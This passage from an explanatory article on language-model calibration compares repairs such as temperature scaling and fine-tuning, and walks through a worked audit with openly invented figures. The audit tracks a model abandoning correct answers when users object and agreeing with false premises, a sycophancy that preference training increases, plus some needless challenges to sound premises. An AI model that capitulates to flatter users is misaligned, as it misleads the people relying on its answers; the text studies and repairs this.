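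Accuracy rose slightly in all four models. In direct comparisons, GPT-4 preferred the fine-tuned model's answers to the original's between 46% and 62% of the time, so the loss of general quality was small at worst. But all the calibration results come from multiple-choice questions, and a model that is well calibrated when choosing among four options can still be overconfident when it writes prose.

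A second version also trains the model to predict the text of the questions and adds an explicit penalty for calibration error. It raised accuracy on similar questions to between 60% and 85%, but ECE was between 0.05 and 0.10, so most of the models lost some calibration. The penalty can't be used alone, because a model that Xiao and colleagues trained only on it guessed at random, with an ECE near zero and 25% accuracy.

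### Which repairs change the text

Temperature scaling, plain or adaptive, can leave the text of an answer unchanged. The developer generates the text from the original probabilities and uses the rescaled ones only to give a confidence score, or to decide when to look up a document or refer a question to a person. A model that says "definitely" will still do so, and users who don't see the confidence score won't benefit from it.

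New demonstrations, screened preference pairs, corrected rewards and averaged weights change what the model writes. Of these, only the scoring-rule rewards and the corrections by Leng and colleagues directly address the confidence a model expresses in words. Rescaling probabilities will not make a model defend a correct answer or challenge a false premise. Fine-tuning on answer letters falls between these two approaches because it changes the weights and may change the prose, but its measured benefit is in the letter probabilities.

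### A worked audit

Suppose a developer has three checkpoints of one model and tests each on the same questions. All the numbers in this audit are invented.

| Measurement | Base | SFT | Preference-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE of answer-letter probabilities | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Accuracy | 61% | 62% | 63% |
| AUROC | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Correct answers dropped after an objection, beyond a neutral remark | 10 points | 12 points | 31 points |
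| False premises corrected | 20% | 48% | 46% |
| Sound premises wrongly challenged | 3% | 5% | 5% |

Preference training more than tripled ECE but barely changed accuracy or AUROC. The probabilities still rank right answers above wrong ones as well as before, so temperature scaling should be enough to correct the calibration. If AUROC had fallen to 0.60, the developer would need calibration-aware fine-tuning or another way of measuring confidence.

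Capitulation also rose at the preference stage, so the developer examines the preference pairs. Where the user's claim is false, raters chose the more agreeable answer about half the time, so the developer has no reason to reweight the pairs or penalise agreement. But one writer supplied 80% of the preferred answers and capitulates 15% of the time, while the writer who supplied most of the rejected answers capitulates 3% of the time. The remedy is a new set of pairs with a better balance of writers.

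False premises are a different problem, because the rate at which the model failed to correct them barely changed after SFT. The preference-trained model failed to correct 54 of 100. When the developer asks it directly for the underlying facts, it gets 33 wrong and 21 right. For the 33 facts the model lacks, the developer needs to add document lookup or train it to abstain. For the other 21, the developer adds demonstrations that pair false premises with sound ones and use only facts the model knows.

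The developer makes these repairs in a different order from the table. New demonstrations come first because they change the SFT checkpoint, and preference training on the new pairs follows. The developer fits the temperature last, because further training would make any earlier value out of date.

The developer then repeats every test on the rebuilt model:

| Measurement | Before repair | After repair |
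|---|---|---|
| ECE, similar questions | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| ECE, a new subject | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| Correct answers dropped, beyond a neutral remark | 31 points | 14 points |
| Valid corrections accepted | 78% | 71% |
| False premises corrected | 46% | 59% |
| Sound premises wrongly challenged | 5% | 8% |
| Preferred by users over the old model | – | 48% |

The model now corrects 13 more of every 100 false premises, but it also wrongly challenges three more of every 100 sound ones. That is a good trade if users ask both kinds of question equally often. If only one question in ten rests on a false premise, the model would make 13 more corrections and 27 more needless challenges per 1,000 questions. In that case, the developer would add more demonstrations with sound premises and train again.

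The developer also has to judge whether the fall in accepted corrections from 78% to 71% is acceptable. It may be acceptable in a tutoring product, where students are often wrong and the benefit is a model that keeps its answers when challenged, but it may not be in a tool for specialists, who often know more than the model. Because the ECE is 0.09 on a new subject, the developer should fit a separate temperature for that subject before showing users a confidence score there.
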